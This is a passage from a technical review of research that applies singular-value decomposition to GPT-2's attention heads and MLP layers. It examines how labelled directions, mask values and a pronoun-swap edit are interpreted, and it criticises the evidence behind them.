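| 10.0 | S1, S5 | First token | All other tokens | not given |
| 10.0 | S3 | Other words | "a", "the", "and" | not given |
| 10.0 | S6 | Names and places | Verbs and function words | not given |
| 10.0 | S7 | Entities | Verbs | not given |
| 10.0 | S20 | The indirect object, in 54–59% of cases | | not given |

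The numbers are clearest for S7 in head 9.6, where entities average +3.52 (standard deviation 1.42) and actions average −4.44 (0.68). In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the direction adds 2.87 for "Jerry" and 2.78 for "Mary", but −4.33 for "went" and −4.17 for "gave". The two averages differ by 7.96, so this direction alone gives a typical entity about 2.7 times as much attention as a typical action. With the mask value of 0.64, the factor falls to 1.9.

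It is less clear that the direction separates names in particular. The four published scores for names range from 2.29 to 2.92, all below the entity average of 3.52, so other tokens in the category must score higher. These may be objects, since Ahmad and colleagues mention elsewhere that S7 also gives high scores to object nouns. "Nouns against verbs" might be a better label, and a prompt about a doctor and a nurse would help test this.

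S28 fits its label less closely. First mentions of names score 5.68 ("Jerry"), 4.05 ("Susan") and 5.22 ("Kevin"), while "the" scores 0.50 and "of" 0.15. But "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, above the 2.07 for the second mentions of "Kevin" and "Marilyn", and "to" scores only slightly lower than those mentions, at 1.93. An opening phrase such as "Jerry and Mary" therefore scores high throughout, so the direction may respond partly to how early a token comes.

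S28 has the highest mask value of the three, and Ahmad and colleagues take this to mean that it contributes most. But a mask value measures only how much of a direction the masked model keeps. If the two sets of scores are in the same units, S7 contributes at least as large a gap as S28 despite its lower mask value. After masking, S7 separates entities from actions by 5.1, while on S28 the first "Kevin" scores 4.6 higher than "the" (4.72 before masking).

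### The first-token direction

Ahmad and colleagues report that S1 gives its highest score to the first token of the prompt in all six heads. They call S1 a start-of-sequence detector and suggest that GPT-2 reuses it across heads and tasks.

According to Franco and Crovella, heads normally put their weight on the first token when the current token needs no meaningful change, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even then. They therefore exclude first-token attention from their analysis.

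If this is right, the first-token direction sets a threshold that other directions have to overcome. In an imaginary head reading 15 tokens, the first might have a score of 3 after the division by 8 and the rest a score of 0. The first token would then get 59% of the attention. If one of the others were a name with a score of 4, the name would get 62% and the first token 23%. Without the first-token direction, the name would get 80%, and on a prompt without names the head would spread its attention evenly and write an average of what it read from all the tokens. The first-token direction thus affects how much the head copies names, which makes it hard to treat as a job separate from name-moving.

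Heads 9.9 and 10.0 have two such directions each. The two directions in each head are perpendicular, as singular vectors must be, yet they have the same label. Either the two differ in a way the label doesn't capture, or the SVD has split one function in two.

### Heads 9.9 and 10.0

In head 9.9, S16 scores the second mention of a name 2.31 lower on average than the first. Ahmad and colleagues call the score "unnormalized", which could mean that it was taken before or after the division by 8. If it was taken before, like the scores for S7, the second mention gets about three quarters of the attention that the first gets, other things being equal. If it was taken after, the second mention gets only a tenth. S51 similarly gives high scores to names early in the prompt and low scores when they recur.

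We can't tell from the prompts whether S16 responds to repetition. In IOI sentences, the second mention of the repeated name always comes later than the first and is the subject of the second clause, so a direction that lowers the score of late names would have the same effect. The three-name prompts that Wang and colleagues used for ablation could separate these explanations, because their third name comes late but is new. If S16 also lowers the third name's score, it responds to position or grammar.

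Franco and Crovella found a clear name signal in the same head, but in a group of directions. They looked at prompts where head 9.9 put more than half its attention on one token, and selected the 12 directions that contributed most regularly. They then measured how much of each token's stream vector lay in the space spanned by the 12 key-side vectors. This measure cleanly separated names from other words, which is good evidence that the head can recognise names, but doesn't show that any one of the 12 directions does so alone.

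Several of the labels for directions in head 10.0 overlap. S6 gives high scores to "Melissa", "Kelly" and "zoo" and low scores to "gave" and "and". S7 separates entities from verbs, as in head 9.6. S3 gives strongly negative scores to "a", "the" and "and", which Ahmad and colleagues describe as an aversion to function words. But for a choice between "Melissa" and "the", lowering the score of "the" has the same effect as raising the score of "Melissa". S3 and S6 could differ in how they treat verbs and places, but both move attention from function words to names.

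The label for S20 has the weakest support. S20 scores the indirect object higher in 54–59% of cases. Ahmad and colleagues say this closely mirrors how often the model gets the task right, but the full model's accuracy in their results is 79%. If the comparison is between the two names, chance would give 50%. They don't state how many prompts they used. With 1,000 prompts, 59% would be a real but slight preference, but with 100, about three of a head's 64 directions would reach 59% by chance alone.

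### How does the head choose the right name?

A name-mover head has to attend to Mary and not to John, but nearly all the labels describe how it finds names in general. S16 and S51 lower the score of John's second mention, but the head would still produce "John" if it copied from the first mention. S20 is the only direction whose label distinguishes Mary from John, and it barely does.

The missing information probably enters at the current position, here the last token, where the S-inhibition heads write the signals that steer the name-movers away from the repeated name. A signal there changes $\hat{x}_i \cdot u_k$, which multiplies the gap between the two names:

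$$\sigma_k \, (\hat{x}_i \cdot u_k)\, \big(v_k \cdot (\hat{x}_{Mary} - \hat{x}_{John})\big)$$

Suppose a direction's key side distinguishes the first name in the prompt from the second. If the signal at the last token changed sign depending on which name was repeated, the direction could favour the correct name every time. But its average score would be the same for first and second names, so it would look useless in a list of average scores by position. Its effect would be visible only if one sorted the scores by each name's role in the sentence.

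Ahmad and colleagues label the attended tokens but not the current token, so they describe only half of each QK direction. They also don't analyze the S-inhibition heads direction by direction. Wang and colleagues list the attention patterns of those heads among the things they didn't understand, so decomposing the heads could add to what is known about the circuit.

### Average mask values across head classes

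The name-movers, backup name-movers and negative name-movers have the highest average QK mask values of all the classes, and all three attend to names from the last position. Ahmad and colleagues plot the averages without giving exact values, so only the ranking is usable.

The ranking also depends on both how much the task needs a head and how many directions the head uses. According to Franco and Crovella, head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, works mainly through a single direction. If the masks kept that direction in full and removed the other 63, the head's average would be 0.016, however important the head was. The name-movers use more directions, which alone would raise their averages.

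### The greater-than heads

To complete the second year in a greater-than prompt, the model needs the last two digits of the first year, such as the "14" in "1314". Ahmad and colleagues measured this token's score along individual directions and how often it was a direction's highest-scoring token.

| Head | Direction | Mean score of the year token | Ranks first | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
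| 9.1 | S31 | 7.09 ± 1.68 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | S3 | 4.79 ± 1.08 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | S26 | 1.86 ± 0.87 | 90.9% | 0.00003 |
| 9.1 | S59 | 2.94 ± 1.86 | 81.8% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | S37 | 4.71 ± 2.18 | 81.5% | 1.00 |
| 9.1 | S32 | 3.90 ± 1.65 | 72.7% | 1.00 |
| 6.9 | S2 | 10.75 ± 2.86 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6.9 | S7 | 4.32 ± 2.48 | 83.3% | 0.000007 |
| 6.9 | S18 | 4.68 ± 2.33 | 83.3% | 0.15 |
| 6.9 | S20 | 4.90 ± 4.97 | 66.7% | 0.99 |
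| 6.9 | S29 | 3.25 ± 3.59 | 50.0% | 0.00001 |

Head 6.9 relies heavily on one strong direction, S2, while head 9.1 relies on several. In head 5.5, which resembles 9.1, directions S28, S47 and S52 all pick out the year token, S28 and S52 each in 87.5% of prompts. S15 gives the year token a mean score of 19.14 (±7.15), the highest in the three heads. Ahmad and colleagues give no mask values for head 5.5.

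The masks suggest that the many directions in head 9.1 are not redundant, although the paper describes them as encoding the year redundantly. The training penalty discourages duplicates, yet five of the six directions kept a mask value of 1.00. Attention scores add up, so five directions that pick out the same token can each be necessary. Their combined mean score is 23.4. If the other tokens scored near zero, this would give the year token a little over half the attention in a 15-token prompt, while S31 alone would give it about 15%.

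The sum also helps explain why S26 has a mask value near zero. S26 ranks the year token first more often than S59, S37 or S32 do, but its mean score is the lowest in the table. Removing S26 lowers the year token's attention by only about a fifth, relative to a token that S26 scores at zero. So how often a direction ranks a token first is a poor measure of how much the head depends on that direction.

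The size of the score doesn't fully explain which directions the masks keep either. In head 6.9, S7 and S20 give the year token similar mean scores, and S7 ranks it first more often, yet the masks keep S20 and remove S7 almost entirely. S20 may also do something useful with the other tokens. Or the two directions may be nearly interchangeable, in which case a second training run could keep S7 instead.

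All these directions show where the heads attend. None of the scores compares one year with another, so they don't support Ahmad and colleagues' broader conclusion that such directions carry out symbolic reasoning. After a head has copied "14", the model must still turn it into a preference for larger endings.

### Several subfunctions, or one function in pieces?

Five directions that all send attention to the same token could respond to different properties of it, even though they look like one function split into five. Suppose S31 responds to digits that follow other digits, and S3 responds to parts of a date. On every greater-than prompt, "14" has both properties, so both directions send attention to it. Text where "14" has only one of these properties would distinguish the directions, such as "1314 dollars" (after other digits) or "May 14" (part of a date). If S31 and S3 still rose and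 fell together on such text, there would be little reason to call them separate subfunctions.

SVD must split some functions into pieces, because it only produces rank-1 parts. Franco and Crovella show this with two heads from the IOI circuit. They count a direction as in use if its contribution remains after they discard the largest set of contributions that add up to zero or less. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly uses one direction, while head 3.0, which attends to an earlier copy of the current token, uses many. Testing whether two tokens are the same is a single function, but the head has to compare them along many dimensions, and each direction can compare only one property.

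Across the heads they studied, the count was usually 20 or fewer and often only 2 or 3. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* likewise found that a few directions were usually enough to match the relative attention of the IOI heads it tested, including all three name-movers. A low count makes a head easier to study, but it isn't the number of jobs the head does. The counts also leave out directions with large negative contributions, which Franco and Crovella think are important for keeping a head from attending to the wrong token.

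The best candidates for separate subfunctions are directions that rank tokens differently. In head 9.9, S16 separates first mentions from second mentions, while the first-token directions do not. But all of these directions affect the same decision about where the head attends. The evidence for separate subfunctions would be stronger if S16 also had a use in text where the head wasn't selecting a name to copy, as with the web addresses in head 10.2.

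### How reliable are the labels?

People chose the labels by looking at the scores of words in templated prompts. Names in these prompts are capitalised, come early and nearly always refer to people, so many different labels fit the same scores. Ahmad and colleagues claim that S1 and S7 of head 9.6 keep their roles across tasks, but they illustrate each with scores from a single example.

Some of the percentages may also come from very few prompts. All five for head 6.9 are multiples of one sixth (100, 83.3, 83.3, 66.7 and 50.0), as they would be with only six prompts. The 99.8% for S3 in head 9.1 requires a sample of about 400 or more, so the sample sizes may have differed between heads. Ahmad and colleagues give the sizes of their datasets but not the number of prompts used to calculate these percentages.

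It is also unclear whether the labelled directions are typical or just the easiest to name. Only 13 of the 192 QK directions in the three name-movers have a label. Ahmad and colleagues say they chose directions in head 9.6 with high mask values, but they don't say how many other directions the masks kept there. They acknowledge that some directions are hard to interpret.

They also never remove a QK direction on its own to see what changes. The masks test the directions causally, but only all together, and a high mask value doesn't confirm that a direction's label is right. Franco and Crovella come closer by removing the part of an earlier head's output that lies along the group of directions a later head is using, which usually makes the model worse at IOI. This is evidence that such groups matter, but it doesn't show what each direction in a group does.

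Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully establish the causal role of each direction, and that separating real causes from correlations remains an open problem. Because they analyse each matrix separately, they may miss behaviour that depends on several components together. The computation may also be spread over weaker directions that they didn't examine, and they tested only standard tasks on GPT-2 small. They suggest activation patching as a next step. According to the formula, removing S7 from head 9.6 makes verbs about 2.7 times as prominent relative to names in that head's attention. An experiment is needed to test whether that changes the name GPT-2 predicts.

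## Can a head's output directions be read as words, and does changing them change the prediction?

An OV direction is easier to label than a QK direction. A QK direction only affects how a head ranks the tokens in the prompt, so researchers have to look at prompts to label it. An OV direction writes to the residual stream, which the unembedding eventually turns into a score for every token, so researchers can work out from the weights alone which words the direction raises the scores of. They can then test the label by changing how much the head writes along the direction and checking which words' scores rise or fall.

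### From an output vector to a list of words

Multiplying an output vector $v_k$ by the unembedding $W_U$ gives one number for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If "her", "she" and "herself" have the highest numbers, the head raises the logits of feminine words whenever it writes a positive amount along $v_k$.

How much it writes depends on the prompt. The direction's direct contribution to the logits is

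$$\sigma_k \, (z \cdot u_k)\, v_k W_U$$

where $z$ is again the attention-weighted average that the head reads. (The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the unembedding.) Only the number $z \cdot u_k$, the direction's activation, changes from prompt to prompt. When it is negative, the head lowers the tokens at the top of the list and raises those at the bottom, so both ends of the list matter.

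The list of top ten words describes only the direct path from the head to the logits. An S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit writes a signal that the name-mover heads use, and the list for that signal could look like nonsense even though the task depends on it. Any vector, even a meaningless one, also has a top ten, so someone has to judge whether the words belong together.

### Early results from GPT-2

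Two researchers proposed this way of reading singular directions in an online post in 2022. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work uses the same method and has the same problems.

The researchers worked mostly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. In one head of layer 22, different directions gave lists of words for cold, rain, animals and killing, which seem to reflect several unrelated functions. Another head in the same layer gave lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, which look more like parts of one broad function. The strongest direction in a head usually gave only very common words. As a check, the researchers applied the method to random matrices and found no themes.

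They estimated that 70–80% of the MLP directions they counted were readable. For OV matrices, they showed examples but gave no count. They did one MLP count by hand, reading 40 directions from the input matrix of each MLP layer in GPT-2 medium and accepting a direction if about 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. For the other, they asked GPT-3 to name a theme for each of the first 30 directions in the MLP matrices of three GPT-2 models, and used a second prompt to check its answers. The readable share often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones.

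The two counts differed on which directions were readable. In the hand count, directions in the middle of the range were readable most often and weaker ones less often, whereas GPT-3's labels showed no decline over the first 30 directions. The percentages are rough because GPT-3 tended to invent themes for meaningless lists, which the second prompt only partly corrected.

Researchers tested a label by subtracting one direction, $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, from a head's OV matrix and running the edited model. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing a "fire" direction from a head in layer 22 lowered the word's probability much more than removing other directions from the same head did. Removing the head's "ice" direction raised the probability of "fire". This is a good design because the other directions serve as controls and any later layers can respond to the edit. But removing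 a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior.

One commenter on the post pointed out that singular vectors become unstable when their singular values are close together, as many seemed to be in the post's graph. One of the researchers agreed in principle but said the graph was misleading because it included the hundreds of zero values beyond rank 64. A new plot showed the 64 nonzero values falling roughly exponentially, with none very close together. Another commenter noted that SVD can't return more directions than a matrix's rank, so it would miss features if the model packed in more than that.

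A third reader asked what would happen if one removed every unreadable direction, or every readable one. This matters because the model may not use a direction even if its word list is readable, and an unreadable direction may still carry a signal to later layers.

### Better labels than the nearest word

The nearest tokens can also give an incomplete label. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *From Weights to Concepts*, which applies SVD to CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. If a direction stands for a red apple but the available labels include only "red" and "apple", choosing the closest label loses half the meaning.

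An alternative is to describe each direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts. The algorithm picks the concept closest to the direction, then picks another that fits the part left over, and repeats this until it has a chosen number of concepts, such as five. The concepts for one direction in layer 23 include "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds". Those for another, in layer 22, include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

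The algorithm favours concepts that resemble the ones it has already chosen, so some of the agreement that makes these lists look convincing comes from the selection method. A better test is whether the weighted sum of the chosen concepts comes close to the original direction. Gentile and colleagues measure both the agreement within each list and the closeness of the sum.

*From Weights to Concepts* also edits the model, using a procedure described in its supplement. To make CLIP rely less on image backgrounds, it uses GPT-5-mini to rate the concept lists of all 4,096 directions in the last four layers. It then sets the singular value to zero for every direction that scores at least 3 out of 5 for describing a background or location. For unsafe content, it removes the highest-scoring directions and gives those with a middling score a singular value of −1, which reverses the head's output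 along those directions.

Gentile and colleagues report that their edits reduce the influence of misleading backgrounds and improve classification without retraining. This is encouraging, particularly because editing the weights affects every later layer. But removing many directions at once tests the labels only as a group. And because CLIP's heads process images, the result is little evidence of whether a language model's directions can be read as words.

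### Fixed directions for "he" and "she"

Ahmad and colleagues measure how much a head in GPT-2 small uses each direction on real prompts. They call the fixed list $v_k W_U$ a logit receptor, and the number $z \cdot u_k$ determines how strongly the head uses it. On the gendered-pronoun prompts, they compare the average activation when the right answer is "he" with the average when it is "she".

| Head | Direction | Top tokens include | Singular value | Activation, "he" prompts | Activation, "she" prompts | Mask value |
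|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | SV1 | his, He, himself | 8.87 | +0.115 | −0.453 | 1.00 |
| 11.8 | SV6 | his, him, he | 6.52 | +0.134 | −0.412 | 1.00 |
| 10.9 | SV0 | her, she, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | +0.652 | 1.00 |
| 10.9 | SV1 | her, she, herself | 7.87 | −0.241 | +0.512 | 0.82 |
| 11.7 | SV0 | herself, her, She | 22.07 | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.00001 |
| 9.7 | SV0 | their, they | 9.23 | −0.334 | −0.174 | 1.00 |
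| 6.3 | SV30 | they, Them | 4.64 | −0.196 | −0.114 | 1.00 |
| 11.8 | SV23 | their, They | 4.32 | −0.278 | −0.143 | 0.87 |

The OV directions count from zero here, so SV0 is the strongest direction in its head.

SV0 of head 10.9 clearly separates the two kinds of prompt. The head writes about −2.5 units along it on "he" prompts and +6.0 on "she" prompts (activation times singular value). Since the list starts with feminine words, the head lowers those words on "he" prompts and raises them on "she" prompts.

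The strongest direction in the table, SV0 of head 11.7, is the "herself" direction mentioned earlier. The mask drops it despite its large singular value. The head writes 16.7 units along this direction on "he" prompts and 17.1 on "she" prompts, so it pushes towards feminine words on both. Other parts of the model must outweigh this push when the answer is "he".

The mask value doesn't depend only on how well a direction separates the prompts, though. SV30 of head 6.3 has a mask value of 1.00, yet it writes only 0.4 units more on one kind of prompt than on the other, about the same difference as for SV0 of head 11.7. The five layers after layer 6 may amplify this small difference, an indirect effect that wouldn't appear in a word list.

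Head 9.7 writes −4.0 units along its "his" direction on "she" prompts but only 1.0 unit on "he" prompts, so it seems mainly to lower the scores of masculine words when the answer is "she". Ahmad and colleagues instead describe the model as activating a "he" or a "she" direction depending on context.

Heads 9.7 and 11.8 each have one direction for "he" words and another for "they" words. These two directions plausibly serve separate functions within each head, though both functions concern pronouns. The two directions in head 10.9 have nearly the same top words and respond to the prompts in nearly the same way, so they may be two parts of one function.

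### Swapping the pronoun signals

To test whether these directions affect the prediction, Ahmad and colleagues replaced their activations with the averages from prompts of the other gender. On a "he" prompt, for example, they would move SV0 of head 10.9 from around −0.273 to +0.652. They calculated the resulting change in what the head writes,

$$s\,\sigma_k \, (a'_k - z \cdot u_k)\, v_k$$

where $a'_k$ is the other gender's average and $s$ is an amplification factor. They summed these changes over the chosen directions and added the total to the residual stream after the last layer.

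The table shows the gap between the logits of the correct pronoun and the opposite one and, in brackets, the share of predictions that flipped. Before the edit, the average gap was +2.53 on "he" prompts and +2.84 on "she" prompts.

| Amplification | "He" prompts, all gender directions | "She" prompts, all gender directions | "He" prompts, masculine directions only | "She" prompts, feminine directions only |
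|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | −1.10 (83.5%) | +1.01 (4.7%) | +0.60 (8.9%) | +2.05 (2.8%) |
| 2 | −3.82 (100%) | −1.73 (67.0%) | −0.44 (43.0%) | +0.35 (12.3%) |
| 5 | −11.80 (100%) | −9.87 (100%) | −3.53 (100%) | −4.75 (99.1%) |
| 10 | −23.96 (100%) | −22.37 (100%) | −8.60 (100%) | −13.04 (100%) |
| 15 | −34.16 (100%) | −32.72 (100%) | −13.50 (100%) | −20.73 (100%) |
| 20 | −42.31 (100%) | −40.82 (100%) | −18.15 (100%) | −27.59 (100%) |

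Without amplification, the swap flips most "he" predictions and hardly any "she" predictions. Amplifying it by a factor of 2 flips every "he" prediction, but "she" predictions need a factor of 5. Ahmad and colleagues' claim that such edits flip pronoun predictions "with perfect accuracy" is true only with amplification.

The percentages also leave out many prompts, because they count only those where the model's first choice was already the expected pronoun. Judging by the published figures, they appear to be based on 79 of the 150 "he" prompts and 106 of the 156 "she" prompts. If so, the unamplified swap flipped 66 predictions on the "he" prompts and 5 on the "she" prompts.

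Some of this difference probably comes from the calculation rather than the directions. Raising the factor from 1 to 2 lowers the gap by about 2.7 logits on both kinds of prompt. A factor of zero means no edit, so extending this trend back to zero should give the original gap. Instead, it gives about +1.6 for "he" prompts, which is 0.9 too low, and +3.75 for "she" prompts, which is 0.9 too high. Extending the trends for the swaps of only masculine or only feminine directions gives the same two values.

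All the edited runs therefore seem to include an extra shift of about 0.9 logits towards "she" that has nothing to do with the swap. This could happen if, for instance, a bias term entered the calculation for the edited runs but not for the original ones, or the reverse. (There is at least one other slip in the results: a summary table lists a change of −19.93 for the feminine directions at a factor of 20, but its own before and after values differ by −30.43.)

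Without the extra shift, the unamplified swap would leave a gap of about −0.2 on "he" prompts and +0.1 on "she" prompts, roughly cancelling the model's preference in both cases without reversing it. The flip rates arguably understate the swap's effect. The original gap, measured as "he" minus "she", differs by about 5.4 logits between the two kinds of prompt, and swapping a few directions at their natural strength accounts for half of that difference.

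Amplifying the edit adds little to this evidence, because almost any vector that favours "she" even slightly would flip the prediction if made large enough. On a "he" prompt, amplifying by a factor of 5 has the same effect as moving SV0 of head 10.9 from −0.273 to about +4.35, nearly seven times its average on real "she" prompts. The model originally preferred "he" by about 13 to 1, but after this edit it prefers "she" by more than 100,000 to 1.

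The edit can also push predictions the wrong way. On "she" prompts, it should favour "he", but when amplified by a factor of 5 or more, the full swap turned a third of the few original "he" predictions into "she". This may be because some activations in these prompts were already beyond the "he" average, so the edit pulled them back towards "she" and amplification strengthened the pull.

The edit is made to the final residual stream, which limits what it can show. Only normalisation and the unembedding come after that point, so if the unembedding maps a vector to "she", adding that vector will favour "she" almost by definition. The result measures the size of the direct contribution. It doesn't show what would happen if head 9.7 itself wrote something different and the later heads and MLP layers could respond. The backup name-movers in the IOI circuit show that later heads can undo much of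 a change. The close match between the full swap and the sum of the two partial swaps also doesn't show that the model combines the directions independently, because the researchers added them together at the final residual stream.

Ahmad and colleagues report no control directions for this experiment. They could have swapped the activations of other directions in the same heads, or added random vectors of the same length, and compared the effects. They could also have checked whether the logits of words other than pronouns stayed the same, since they claim that such edits leave other computations intact. The much smaller 2022 experiment on "fire" included a comparison with other directions.

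### Can an edit work for the wrong reason?

Changing a component's internal vector along a direction can produce the expected prediction even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They study a kind of patching that copies the vector's value along a chosen direction from a run on one prompt into a run on another, leaving everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged.

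Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, it computes three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which is $x$. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. All the information reaches the output through the third.

Suppose we now patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two values, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes 5. The patch leaves the third value unchanged. It changes the output by using variation in the first value, which the output ignores, to activate a normally inactive path through the second. This result could make it seem that the network stores its input along the patched direction.

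Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They first searched the activations of MLP layer 8's 3,072 neurons, using gradient descent to look for a direction that carries information about the order of the names in IOI prompts. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the logit gap between the two names. But $W_{out}$ maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero, and when the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer increased the gap by 8%. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

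A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same checks. Patching along it reduced the gap by 140.7%, so the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name-movers' query matrices map to zero. The researchers argue that such patches are safer in the residual stream, because everything that earlier components contribute at that position has to pass through it.

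Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider these cases ordinary facts about how a network arranges its information, since hidden values from real inputs usually overlap with directions that the next matrix maps to zero. They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third hidden value is supposed to be the genuine path, but when they remove the part of it that the next matrix maps to zero, patching along the rest changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

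That calculation depends on scale. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, shorter than length 1, whereas the patches in the original study use vectors of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, this part is exactly the direction that the output reads, and patching along it gives 5. The genuine path therefore passes the test, but so does the misleading direction, because removing its ignored part leaves the same vector. This supports a weaker version of the objection, that the test can't distinguish the two in a network this small.

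The other dispute is about how to measure success. The patch in MLP layer 8 removed nearly half of the logit gap but changed the prediction in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the prediction. The pronoun results raise the same question: the unamplified swap on "she" prompts cuts the gap by almost two thirds but changes only 4.7% of predictions. For a single direction, the gap seems more informative, provided that researchers don't describe a smaller gap as control over the prediction.

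Singular directions with non-zero singular values avoid the simplest form of the illusion. Changing the input along $u_k$ always changes the output along $v_k$, because no part of $u_k$ lies in the space that the matrix maps to zero. For example, the input vectors of $W_{out}$'s non-zero directions all lie outside the 2,304 dimensions that caused the illusion in MLP layer 8. Singular directions also come from the weights, so a researcher can't adjust them until a patch happens to work.

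This protection covers only the matrix that the directions come from. The output vectors of $W_{in}$ can still lie partly in dimensions that $W_{out}$ ignores. Two singular directions in one head could also write signals that later layers normally cancel, and changing only one of them would then create an effect that never occurs in ordinary use. Makelov and colleagues also describe the illusion as a patch that separates two effects that usually cancel.

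The illusion is a minor concern for the pronoun swap as Ahmad and colleagues ran it, because no later layer remained to cancel anything. It would matter more in a stronger experiment that changed the directions where the heads write them. One could check for it there by replacing the entire output of heads 9.7, 10.9 and 11.8 with their output from prompts of the other gender. If changing the selected directions altered the prediction but replacing the entire outputs did not, the directions would be misleading about what the heads normally do.

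## Can MLP layers be split in the same way?

An OV matrix's output is the sum of the outputs of its singular directions, so researchers can study each direction separately. They can't do this for the input matrix of an MLP layer, because the nonlinear function after it makes each direction's effect depend on the others.

### Why the input directions interfere

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) describes an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons. Without the biases, the sum is

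$$y = \sum_n f(x \cdot r_n)\, o_n$$

where $r_n$ is the direction that neuron $n$ reads and $o_n$ is the direction it writes. Each neuron therefore has its own path through the layer. A singular direction of $W_{in}$ doesn't, because it usually feeds many neurons at once, and each neuron receives the total from all the directions:

$$x \cdot r_n = \sum_k \sigma_k (x \cdot u_k)\, v_{kn}$$

The function $f$ acts on this total, not on the separate terms. In GPT-2, $f$ is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into almost zero.

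Suppose two singular directions feed one neuron, and each adds 2 to its input when active. Everything else, including the bias, adds −3.

| Active directions | Neuron's input | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.00 |
| First only | −1 | −0.16 |
| Second only | −1 | −0.16 |
| Both | 1 | 0.84 |

Each direction alone slightly lowers the neuron's output. If the effects added up, both together would give about −0.31, but they give 0.84. The neuron detects that both properties are present, so describing what each direction does alone would leave out this function.

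The singular directions write perpendicular patterns across the neurons, but they can still interfere with each other. For example, with two neurons and a simpler $f$ that sets negative values to zero, one direction could write the pattern (1, 1) and another the perpendicular pattern (1, −1). Applying $f$ to each pattern separately gives (1, 1) and (1, 0), which add up to (2, 1), but applying it to their sum gives (2, 0).

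SVD also doesn't account for which neurons the nonlinearity $f$ acts on. Multiplying $W_{in}$ by a matrix that rotates the 3,072-dimensional neuron space would leave the input vectors $u_k$ and the singular values unchanged. But the layer would generally compute something else, because $f$ would act on different combinations of the inputs.

The output matrix is easier to split because nothing nonlinear follows it within the layer. If $n$ is the vector of neuron outputs, the layer writes

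$$\sum_k \sigma_k (n \cdot u_k)\, v_k$$

plus the bias. These parts add up exactly, and researchers can read each $v_k$ as a list of words, just as they do for an OV direction. But $u_k$ now reads a combination of neurons instead of a direction in the residual stream. To say what kind of text activates the part, one has to go back through $f$ and the whole input matrix.

### What the masks show about MLPs

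Ahmad and colleagues apply GELU between the two masked MLP matrices, so it acts on a mixture of values from the real and corrupted prompts.

This makes the mask values harder to interpret than those of an OV matrix. In the example above, suppose the first direction is active only on the real prompt, while the second is active on both the real and the corrupted prompt. Masking the second direction changes nothing, so its mask value can fall to zero. The masks would then keep the first direction and prune the second, even though the first raises the neuron's output only because the second is active and would otherwise lower it slightly.

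The masks do suggest that each task depends on a limited part of the MLP layers. Ahmad and colleagues give no separate sparsity figure for MLPs, but their totals can be used to calculate the minimum share of MLP directions pruned. MLP matrices hold 18,444 of GPT-2 small's 37,020 non-zero directions. Even if all of the roughly 3,210 directions kept for IOI were in MLPs, the masks would have pruned 82% of the MLP directions. The same calculation gives at least 90% for greater-than and 93% for gendered pronouns.

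Sparse MLP masks are the main evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' claim that single MLPs, like single heads, contain several interpretable computations, but sparsity alone doesn't show that the remaining MLP directions have separate functions. They plot the MLP masks for IOI, but every direction they label is in an attention head, and their pronoun experiment changes only OV directions.

The gap matters most for the greater-than task, where the labelled attention directions don't explain how the model compares years. According to *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, the greater-than circuit relies heavily on MLP computation. A direct test would be to change the activation of one MLP output direction, recompute the later layers, and measure whether the model's preference for later years changes.

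### Detector-effector units

Xue and Andrzejak (2026) focus mainly on MLP layers in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They call each singular direction of an MLP matrix a detector-effector unit. The input vector (the detector) responds to a pattern, and the output vector (the effector) carries the unit's output meaning.

They then score each unit's direct contribution to a prediction, a step they call Subspace Contribution Analysis. A natural way to score a unit in the output matrix is to use the formula for an OV direction's direct contribution to the logits, replacing $z$ with the neuron outputs $n$.

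Such a score shows which units matter on a given prompt, which a word list alone can't do. But it leaves out what later layers do with a unit's output, as a word list does.

A score like this is also harder to define for the input matrix. Each unit's detector reads the residual stream, which is convenient for labelling, but its effector writes to the neurons before the nonlinearity. The unit's effect therefore depends on what the other units write to the same neurons, as in the two-direction example.

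Xue and Andrzejak tested their framework on GPT-2 models and report that it finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network. One such method is the transcoder, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes as a wider MLP layer trained to imitate the original while activating only a few of its neurons at a time. Each transcoder neuron reads one direction, applies its own nonlinearity and writes one direction, and this avoids the interference between singular directions. But the transcoder only approximates the original layer, which is Xue and Andrzejak's main objection to trained substitutes.

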